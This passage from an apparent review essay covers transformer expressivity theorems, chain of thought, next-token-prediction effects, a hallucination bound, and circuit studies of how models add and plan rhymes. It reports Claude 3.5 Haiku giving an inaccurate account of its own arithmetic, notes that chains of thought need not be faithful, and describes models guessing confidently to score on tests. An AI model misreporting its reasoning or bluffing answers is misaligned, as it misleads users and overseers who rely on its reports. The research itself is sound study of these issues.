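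$$Q_\#\ \land\ (Q_b\ \textbf{since}\ Q_\#)$$

It is true when the string ends in # and there is nothing but b's between that # and an earlier one. For example, "#bb#" satisfies it and "#ab#" does not.

Their match holds for transformers in which each attention head attends to exactly one position, never the current one, and the network is not given position numbers. Yang and colleagues defend the attention assumption by noting that real transformers often concentrate on very few positions. They also cite parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Transformers with soft attention could compute parity in principle, but trained ones fail to learn it, and transformers whose heads each attend to one position cannot compute it.

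Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, kept soft attention but fixed the precision, and they too left out position numbers in their main result. Their transformers match a smaller logic whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position". Li and Cotterell tested this result by training small networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and evaluating them on strings of 41 to 500. At least one of 15 training runs reached 100% accuracy on each of five patterns that the logic can define, but no run did on any of seven patterns outside it. The best run on parity scored 52.1%, close to chance, while an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time scored 100%.

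These theorists disagree about which simplification is closest to a real model. Merrill and Sabharwal call fixed-precision transformers artificially limited. An earlier proof implies that such networks cannot recognise a's followed by equally many b's, yet trained transformers have learned a harder version of that pattern. Li and Cotterell reply that growing precision makes transformers look more powerful than they are. Their experiments support this well, because the strings were short enough for attention to cover every position and the networks still failed where the theory predicted. But those networks lacked the position information that real models normally have, so commercial models need not have the same failures. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) warn that small choices like this can change the results considerably.

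### What chain of thought adds

The results so far concern a single forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof no longer applies once a model can write tokens and read them back, as a chain of thought allows.

Writing out intermediate steps helps a model find the parity of a string, which is whether it has an odd or even number of 1s. For 1011, the model can write "odd, odd, even, odd", changing the word whenever the next symbol is a 1. Each step needs only the previous word and one new symbol, so the model can handle strings of any length without more layers.

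*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, shows how much power this adds. The gain is small if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length, the model can recognise every regular language, a class of patterns that includes parity. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result for a polynomial number of steps, such as the square or cube of the length: transformers can then solve exactly the problems in the class P. Computer scientists often use P as a rough definition of what a computer can feasibly solve.

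*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that transformers can solve more problems as the limit on their chain-of-thought steps grows. For inputs of length *n*, there are yes-or-no problems that no transformer can solve in about *n* steps but that some transformer can solve in about *n*<sup>1.01</sup> steps. The same holds for larger limits.

A comparison with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, had already given a much coarser result, in which the larger limit was the ninth power of the smaller one. Le and colleagues refined it by padding the input with meaningless symbols, which makes the same number of steps a smaller limit relative to the input's length. If one small increase in the limit added no computational power, padding would show that the next increase added none either, and so on up to the ninth power. The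 coarser result rules that out, so the small increase must add computational power.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the theorems prove that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. The theorems also treat the intermediate tokens purely as working memory. A model could use that memory equally well if the tokens meant nothing to a human reader, so the theorems don't guarantee that a chain of thought is readable or faithful.

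### Does having a formula make a model logical?

Merrill and Sabharwal reasonably conclude that their result challenges a rigid division between neural networks and symbolic systems. For this kind of transformer, a logical sentence determines the answer to every input. This gives the claim that models are lawful a precise form, but it does not imply that a model is inferential.

The formula describes the symbols in the text and their positions, and it need not express a valid argument about the text's subject. For example, a network that answers "valid" to any argument containing the word "therefore" has the formula ∃*i*. therefore(*i*), which means that the word occurs somewhere. This describes the network perfectly, but the network would also answer "valid" to "If it rained, the lawn is wet. The lawn is wet, therefore it rained", even though a sprinkler could have wet the lawn. Every transformer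 covered by the theorem has a formula, including any that reason badly, so having a formula does not make a model a good reasoner.

Merrill and Sabharwal also show that, as a consequence of the theorem, the whole computation can be reduced to a single division of whole numbers. For any input, simple logical formulas define two numbers, and one binary digit of their quotient is the network's answer. In Marr's terms, the theorem guarantees a match at the computational level, but the network's procedure could still be quite different, so the result doesn't imply that language models think by long division.

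The formula may also be far too large to read. In Yang and colleagues' proof, one rewriting step can make a program exponentially larger, and a formula with billions of parts would explain a network no better than a list of its weights. Merrill and Sabharwal hope that translating networks into this logic could help people interpret them, because each part of a formula is a condition on the input, but they left the translation of real transformers to future work.

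Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that models only appear to reason. They focus mainly on abduction, inferring a likely cause from an effect, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. They say that a model generates text from learned associations, without explicit logical rules or deliberate testing of hypotheses. In their view, a model asked who first walked on the Moon answers "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most common way to continue such a sentence. When asked to think step by step, it imitates the way people write out their reasoning.

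The theorems do not refute this, because a formula that a logician could write down is not a rule that the model looks up. But the argument gives too much weight to randomness. Floridi and colleagues call even greedy decoding effectively stochastic, or random, partly because training starts from random weights. A calculator's sums are not random just because someone chose the calculator by tossing a coin. Knowing that a model learned from statistics also doesn't tell us what procedure it learned.

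Floridi and colleagues are more convincing when they say that a model working from text alone cannot check its explanation against the world. They exclude systems with added tools, such as web search, which many current products include.

The limits on a single forward pass matter more than the existence of a formula for deciding whether a model's procedure is alien. To find out whether a long row of 1s has an even number of them, a person can count them one at a time. A forward pass has too few layers to do this if the row is long enough, so it must use a more parallel method or fail. With a chain of thought, a model can work through the row much as the person does. Experiments are needed to find out which method a trained model actually uses.

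### Predictions from next-token training

The theorems show what a transformer could compute, but people who ask whether models are predictable usually want to know what a trained one will do. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to work this out from the models' training task, predicting the next word of internet text. They borrowed the approach from biology. Clark's nutcrackers live on seeds that they bury and dig up months later, so one would expect them to remember places well, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than related birds that depend less on buried seeds.

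McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would be more accurate on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones. They also predicted higher accuracy when the correct answer was probable text and, to a smaller extent, when the input was probable. They expected these effects even for tasks with a fixed rule, where probability should make no difference.

The argument about answers is Bayesian. Bayes' rule combines the evidence for an answer with how probable the answer was beforehand:

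$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\ \propto\ P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\times P(\text{output})$$

If a system applies a cipher's rule perfectly, the first factor on the right is zero for every wrong answer, so a wrong answer has zero probability however common it is in text. But suppose the system is unsure of the rule, and the coded message favours the correct sentence over a wrong one by only 4 to 1. If both sentences are equally common in text, the correct one has a probability of 0.8. If the wrong one is ten times as common, the odds become 4 to 10 and the correct sentence's probability falls to 0.29. A system that is good at prediction will then choose the wrong sentence.

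McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was a shift cipher, in which the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Other tasks showed similar gaps:

| GPT-4's task | What varied | More probable case | Less probable case |
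|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | Correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encode text in a shift cipher | Input | 21% | 11% |

A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also applied the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula correctly to 328, but got the answer wrong when the formula used slightly different numbers.

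The effect of task frequency is weaker evidence for the theory than the effect of answer probability, because any learner does better with more practice, whatever its training objective. But when GPT-4 applies the same rule and does better only because the answer is a more likely sentence, next-word prediction provides a much more specific explanation. McCoy and colleagues conclude that we should treat language models as a distinct kind of system, not test them as if they were people. They therefore see models as both unlike us and partly predictable, although familiar content also sways people's reasoning.

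### What changed with reasoning models

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to solve problems with a chain of thought, so the model was a direct test of whether this pattern would persist under a different kind of training. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. The pattern persisted on the cipher, where accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, although the model's weakest result was close to GPT-4's result on probable sentences.

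With o1, the difference between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. It formed acronyms from the first letter of each word with 100% accuracy, and from the second letter, a much rarer task, with 99.9% accuracy. A difference can be hard to detect when scores are this close to the maximum, so McCoy and colleagues made some tests harder. When they gave o1 lists in which every word began with "i", it sorted them more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also used far more tokens in its hidden chain of thought for the rare acronyms than for the common ones, despite the nearly identical accuracy.

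McCoy and colleagues say that both results fit their approach, since reasoning training should help with such tasks and next-word training should leave traces. This makes the approach hard to refute, because one can use the two pressures to explain either a large gap or a small one after seeing it. The prediction about the gap's direction is still testable, because o1 could have done equally well on probable and improbable answers. No published study appears to have repeated these tests on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

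### Why training leads to false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a different prediction, about hallucinations (plausible but false statements). They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their argument compares writing a true statement with recognising one. Imagine a test in which half of the statements come from error-free training data and the other half are randomly chosen errors. Any language model can serve as a judge if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that

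$$\text{error rate}\ \geq\ 2\times\text{misjudgement rate}\ -\ \frac{|V|}{|E|}\ -\ \delta$$

The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and the misjudgement rate is the share of its verdicts in the test that are wrong. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and false statements. A birthday has one valid date and 364 false ones, so the fraction |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. If the training data contain no clue to someone's birthday, the judge can do no better than chance and misjudges about half of the statements. The lower bound on the error rate then rises to nearly 100%.

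The last term, *δ*, measures poor calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, *δ* is small when the total probability a model assigns to the statements it counts as valid matches their share of the real text. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, because a model whose total was too high or too low could lower its training penalty by rescaling its probabilities.

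For isolated facts such as birthdays, we can estimate a pretrained model's minimum error rate by counting the facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, we should expect the model to give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. This estimate uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose ten training sentences mention birthdays, five of them Einstein's, three Marie Curie's, and one each for two other people. The single mentions make up two-tenths of the sample, which suggests that about two-tenths of future questions will be about people who don't appear in it. For those people, the model can only guess or decline to answer.

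The prediction therefore uses the birthdays that appear once in the training data to estimate how many never appear. It doesn't imply that the model forgets the ones that appear once. The full theorem also subtracts an allowance for chance, about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and 1.5 with a hundred million.

The bound does not depend on transformers or on predicting one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues note that people also speak one word at a time. In their account, the errors come from fitting the overall distribution of text, even if every sentence in it is true. Their definition of an error is better than the one in Kalai and Vempala (2024). As *Innovation* (2026) explains, the earlier framework had no separate notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia counted as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement not in Wikipedia, even a true one.

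Hallucinations are not inevitable, however. A program that looks up answers in a reliable database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. The bound does not rule this out, because such a program is badly calibrated as a model of text. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated, so the bound does not determine the error rate of a released assistant.

Kalai and colleagues argue that released assistants still make things up because developers try to do well on tests that reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. With a nine-point penalty, guessing improves the expected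 score only if the model is more than 90% sure of its answer.

This makes hallucination look much less alien, since students also bluff in exams. But the explanation of why hallucination persists is weaker than the proof about pretraining, because it shows that guessing would improve scores on common tests but doesn't show how much of the hallucination those tests cause.

### Which oddities the theories foresee

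Even before a new pretrained model is tested, these theories give good reasons to expect that it will state false details about obscure people and make more mistakes when the right answer is an unlikely string of words. They also give reasons to expect that it will do poorly on tasks that require many sequential steps if it has to answer in one forward pass.

Predictions from the training objective are less useful for failures that depend on a model's design. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many D's there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. They attribute the errors to a model poorly suited to the task rather than to missing facts, and mention the same difficulty with tokens as in the "strawberry" example. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly found one D. No one could have predicted V3's failure on this word knowing only that it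 was trained to predict text.

The theories also don't predict the content of most mistakes. McCoy and colleagues' approach suggests that GPT-4 will replace a sentence it cannot decode with a more probable one, but not that the replacement will mention the apocalypse. The formulas, the cipher tests and the hallucination bound gave no reason to expect subliminal learning, in which one model passes a preference to another through data that seem unrelated to that preference.

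## Circuit studies of arithmetic

Addition is a useful task for comparing a model's procedure with a person's. Every sum has one right answer, most people know the school method, and a model can answer a short sum in one forward pass, without a chain of thought. For 36 + 59, a child learns to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 tens, for a total of 95. Researchers have traced sums like this through several models and found procedures that differ from the school method.

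### Two paths to 95

Ameisen and colleagues gave 36 + 59 to Claude 3.5 Haiku. To learn what each feature responds to, they also ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the model works on different aspects of the answer in parallel.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for the sum of two such numbers, which activates a feature for "about 92". Another path finds the last digit and ignores size. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits. This feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table and leads to "ends in 5". A third path has intermediate precision.

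An estimate and a last digit are enough to determine the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and 95 is the only one within five of the estimate, 92. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would give 95, while an estimate of 89 would give 85. The model does not need to carry a 1, because its estimate is already based on both numbers in full.

The memorised pairs may look like a detour, but the network's design makes some step of this kind necessary. A feature adds a contribution from each number and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose a single feature had to detect every sum that equals 5. If *u* and *v* are the contributions of the first and second number, then

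$$[u(1)+v(4)]+[u(2)+v(3)]=[u(1)+v(3)]+[u(2)+v(4)]$$

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which is wrong. The network avoids this by first detecting particular pairs and then collecting those with the same result.

Interventions support the division into paths. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the account is not exact. Suppressing the size features on the input numbers disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

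The model uses the same pair feature even when nobody has asked for a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal, the feature helped predict the year 1995, apparently because volume numbers counted up from 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year became 1998. They don't yet know how the model works out that such a text requires addition.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of features in single neurons of another company's model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including neurons for the last digit and the tens digit of the sum. It also reports neurons that distinguish odd sums from even ones.

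### The model's account of carrying the one

Anthropic's researchers also asked Haiku for a one-word answer to 36 + 59, then asked how it had got the answer. The model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. It didn't mention the estimating or table paths, though the graph for its answer contained the same features for both as before. A graph can miss steps, so it can't rule out a carry somewhere in the network, but the interventions show that the two paths perform much of the computation.

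The researchers suggest that training produced the two abilities separately. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, nearly all of which describe the school method. It learned to add as training adjusted its weights to make correct answers more probable, and this did not require its method to match its explanation.

When models write out their working, they appear to use the school method. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sorted the text of solutions to 101 sums with four- and six-digit numbers into groups, including statements that add one column and statements that record a digit and a carry. This analysis covers only the text, but later forward passes can use a carry that the model has written down. Haiku's explanation may therefore accurately describe how a model adds in a chain of thought,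 but not how it answered in one word.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B store numbers. The models correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, of sums of two numbers below 100.

They found that the models represent a number partly as a position on several dials. On a dial with ten marks, numbered 0 to 9, the number 36 points to 6. Turning the dial by another 59 marks takes it round five full times and nine marks further, so it ends at 5. In other words, 6 and 9 make 15, which lands on 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark used dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks, together with a straight line along which larger numbers lie further out. With one dial and the line, the points form a helix, like a coiled spring. The full formula is

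$$\text{helix}(a)=C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\Big]^{\top}$$

The brackets hold the number *a* itself and two coordinates for each of the four dials, nine entries in all. The matrix *C* converts them into the model's activations. For 36 + 59 the dials read as follows:

| Marks on the dial (period) | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum's position means |
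|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | Its last two digits are 95 |

The dial with 100 marks would be enough if the model could read it exactly. But its marks are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error turns 95 into 94 or 96. The ten-mark dial tolerates larger errors because its marks are 36 degrees apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise conjecture that models use dials for accuracy, and they have preliminary evidence that GPT-J would add much less accurately with the straight line alone.

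To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran a sum and calculated the helix that best fitted the activations for its first number. They then inserted this helix while the model worked on a sum with a different first number. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the original sum's answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activations. A fit with as many terms but no dials raised it by only 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. This is good evidence that the dials carry most of the information about a number that GPT-J uses for addition. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix raised the score by only 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real activations, so the model probably stores other information about numbers too.

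Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the calculation through GPT-J's layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the answer.

The missing step is the turning of the dial. One could calculate the sum's position from the two inputs with the school identity

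$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models do something like this, but they could not isolate it in the network. They showed that helices for 36 and 59 go in and a helix for 95 comes out. "Turning a dial" describes how these helices are related, but no one has observed a model performing that operation. The helix for the sum also had less effect on the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

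*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that repeating patterns like these dials occur in the number representations of many different language models. In models trained only on addition, the tokenizer determined whether the patterns appeared.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, started from single neurons instead. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and concluded that the models have no single method. Each important neuron applies a simple rule of thumb, or heuristic. The neuron activates when the numbers fit a certain pattern, and makes matching answers slightly more probable.

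One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, so it favours 158, the right answer to 226 − 68, along with many wrong ones. For 36 + 59, one hypothetical neuron might favour answers in the nineties, another odd answers and a third multiples of 5. None of them computes the sum, but 95 is the only answer that all three favour.

The team identified a circuit that accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance on their measure. About 200 neurons per layer within it, or roughly 1.5%, were enough for correct answers. An automatic procedure then matched 91% of these neurons to types such as "the result lies in a certain range" or "the first number is even".

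The researchers tested the types of heuristic by switching neurons off. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The model could still answer many of the affected problems because other heuristics supported the same answer. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers removed the neurons that matched a particular problem than when they removed the same number that did not match. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

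The account is less successful at explaining mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues expected problems that Llama3-8B got wrong to have too few matching neurons, but those problems had more on average, and the neurons' combined support for the right answer was only slightly lower. The researchers also defined the categories themselves, and could assign a neuron to one if its strongest responses overlapped with it by 60%. A label such as "result between 150 and 180" may therefore describe only approximately what a neuron does.

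### Digits, words and code

People can recognise 36 + 59 in a story about apples or a line of Python. A model that does arithmetic with a bag of heuristics might use different heuristics for each format. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models by separately finding the most important neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and code.

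The three sets overlapped most when the researchers kept only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Averaging out the activity of the shared neurons quickly impaired the arithmetic, while averaging out the same number of random neurons had little effect. When the researchers instead kept the shared neurons and averaged out the rest in the later layers, a few hundred per layer were nearly enough for addition and subtraction. They left attention and the earlier layers intact throughout.

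The models sometimes solved a problem in one format and failed it in another. Llama-3-8B got 97% of multiplications right as code but 65% as word problems. Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from a successful run into a failed run on the same numbers written as symbols. This corrected over 97% of the wrong additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the wrong multiplications. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost nothing.

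They infer that failures come from the state of a shared circuit and not from the use of a different one. The experiment does not establish the first part of this inference. The copied activations come from a run that had already computed the answer, so the test shows that the rest of the network can read the answer from the same neurons in either format. It does not show why the original attempt failed. The model may never have identified the right numbers or operation.

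The neurons had similar but not identical roles across formats. For addition, 54% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same heuristic types in all three formats. The average across the four operations was 31%, though partial agreement was considerably higher.

### Do the accounts conflict?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides the field into researchers who find an algorithm and researchers who find heuristics. Later work suggests that much of this division comes from describing the same process using different units of analysis. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that help to add numbers. These neurons fall into separate groups, each of which computes the sum's remainder when divided by a particular number. A neuron that favours odd answers can therefore be described either as a heuristic or as part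 of a group that computes the remainder after division by 2.

Feucht and colleagues studied how a model answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. When they transferred the relevant activations into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 and never named a month. For questions the model had got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the same transfer produced the correct sum (here, 30) in 63% of cases, which means that in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month.

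The two-path account also fits this picture, with the ten-mark dial providing the last digit and the 100-mark dial and the straight line providing the approximate size. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* proposed a similar division in 2024, in which feed-forward layers estimate the size of the sum and attention layers mainly compute whether it is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark disagree about where the addition happens, because they found that feed-forward layers did most of it in GPT-J. Ameisen and colleagues also found features that no small set of dials describes well, such as one for numbers that start with 95.

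| Account | Models | How much it explains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer research model | Most interventions on 36 + 59 had the expected effect | Why one of them gave 91 instead of 92; how the model recognises that it should add |
| Helix | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | About 86% of the effect of the real activations in GPT-J | How the network combines two dial positions |
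| Bag of heuristics | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | 91% of the important neurons in Llama3-8B fit a named type | Why particular problems go wrong |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the accounts. Researchers still disagree about whether the parts form a general method, and studying longer sums is the best way to investigate this.

### Longer sums

Many models write a long answer one digit at a time from left to right, so they must choose the first digit before writing the columns to its right, where a carry might come from. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B does this when adding three ten-digit numbers.

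They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units to 11. In the hundreds column, these are worth 1.4 and 0.11, or 1.51 together, so the carry is 1. If the total were 0.99, a slight overestimate would produce a false carry and make the hundreds digit one too high. The model's errors did cluster near such thresholds. Probes could often recover the correct digit from the activations even when the model wrote the wrong one, and the researchers used this to correct mistakes. Most of this evidence comes from probes, so it is weaker than the patching results for short sums, but the proposal explains why so many errors are off by exactly one.

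*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) regards the addition mechanisms as "sound circuitry", internal organisation that would justify trusting a model's answers. That is reasonable for short sums in the better models, but *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) found that a good internal arrangement of numbers did not lead a model to learn a rule that works for longer numbers. Accuracy still collapsed as the numbers gained digits, though the tests could not fully separate trouble with adding long numbers from trouble with representing them.

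Transformers can learn to carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model, trained only on multiplication, that developed an explicit internal carry once the answer's digits had spaces between them. The paper suggests that large models lack a systematic carry because their training data never required them to learn one.

### How people add in their heads

Most people can describe how they would work out 36 + 59. Some picture the columns and carry the 1, while others add 60 to 36 and subtract 1. Psychologists have found that these steps rely on memory, estimation and checking.

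Adults know many single-digit sums by heart, but LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz reported in 1996 that adults often use other methods when the sum is more than 10. For 6 + 9, an adult might add 10 to 6 and then subtract 1.

People also use a number's approximate size and whether it is odd or even. In 1978 Ashcraft and Battaglia asked adults to judge whether simple sums were correct, and the adults rejected wildly wrong answers faster than nearly correct ones. Krueger and Hallford found in 1984 that people also reject a wrong answer faster if it is odd when it should be even, or the reverse. Haiku and the Llama models use similar signals to produce an answer, whereas the participants were checking one they had been given.

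Estimation and exact calculation are partly separate in people too. In 1999, Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues taught bilingual adults new sums in one of their languages. The participants gave exact answers more slowly when tested in their other language, but the language made no difference for approximate answers.

People's reports of their own arithmetic are also sometimes wrong. In 1998, Siegler and Stern gave children problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. Many came to answer too quickly to have added and then subtracted, but still said they had done so. Haiku's mistaken account of carrying the one is a similar error, although the children had recently used the method they described, and Haiku may never have carried a digit in a one-word answer.

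### Alien in procedure, but only in part

For a short sum in one forward pass, the models' procedure differs from the ones people report. People usually work in sequence and hold an intermediate result in mind, such as the carried 1 or the 96 from which they subtract. Haiku estimates the total and finds the last digit in parallel, then produces the number that fits both. This method is unfamiliar, but a person could follow it, and each of its ingredients has a human counterpart.

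The helix is weaker evidence of an alien procedure than it may seem, because it describes how a network stores and combines numbers at a level below the steps a person could report. It should be compared with whatever the brain does when "15" comes to mind for 6 + 9, which the psychological experiments above don't reveal. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that ordinary decimal notation is also a system of dials, with periods of 10, 100 and so on.

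The claim also doesn't apply to sums that a model writes out in columns, where the visible steps are the ones children learn. The circuit studies cover models released between 2021 and 2025, most of them small, so a larger or newer model could add differently.

There is much stronger evidence that the models' arithmetic is lawful. When researchers changed particular activations, the models gave particular wrong answers, often the ones the researchers had predicted. Errors also have causes inside the network, such as weak support for the right answer or an estimate close to a threshold. Wen and colleagues model the error in the carry estimate as random noise, but this describes many sums statistically and does not mean that chance decides any one of them.

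## Circuit studies of inference and planning

A correct answer to a logical question is weak evidence that a model reasoned, because the model could have memorised the answer or guessed it from familiar wording. Researchers can get better evidence from the model's activations. If the argument requires an intermediate conclusion, they can look for that conclusion there, replace it with another, and check whether the model then gives the answer that follows from the replacement.

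### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person who didn't know this by heart could first recall that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "Texas", so if the model takes the first step, it must do so within the forward pass.

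The attribution graph includes that step. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model likely to name some capital. Together, the two groups make "Austin" more likely.

The researchers tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. The model therefore identifies the state separately from choosing what kind of answer to give.

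In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised sentence about Dallas can't explain the new answer. When they substituted the features of a place that isn't a US state, they sometimes had to activate them more strongly to change the answer, perhaps because such places fit less naturally into a circuit for states.

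Haiku also has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that doesn't go through Texas. Text about Texas often mentions both cities, so a direct association between them would help a model predict such text. In this example, both routes lead to the same answer. The swap shows that the longer route can determine the answer, but not how much each route contributes without intervention. People can also use both routes, since someone who grew up in Dallas would answer from memory but could still give the two-step argument.

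A network that works in steps also needs a way to use an intermediate result without writing it out. Haiku correctly completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. By default, its features for 4 + 5 favor the output 9. When other features indicate that a multiplication is still to come, the 4 + 5 features also activate a circuit that uses the 9 in the next step.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

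In these studies, planning means choosing a later word first and then choosing earlier words that lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku wrote the second line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because a model writes one token at a time, the researchers expected it to improvise the line and pick a rhyming word only at the end.

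Researchers found that the model had candidates for the last word of the second line ready at the line break, before it wrote that line. Features for the sound "it" activated features for rhyming words, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the features for these two words at the line break and activated a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the probability of the last word changed. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect.

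The planned word also affected the rest of the line. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose a transition that suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated "rabbit" or "green" at the line break and let the model write the whole line. The line ended with the activated word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the published "rabbit" lines ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may stand for the animal as well as the word.

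This finding is strong evidence that a system trained to predict the next word can look further ahead. Predicting a poem well requires some anticipation of the rhyme, so training probably rewards it. The procedure isn't alien, because people who write couplets often think of the rhyme first. But the plan covers only one line, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either their tool missed the features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan.

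### Syllogisms

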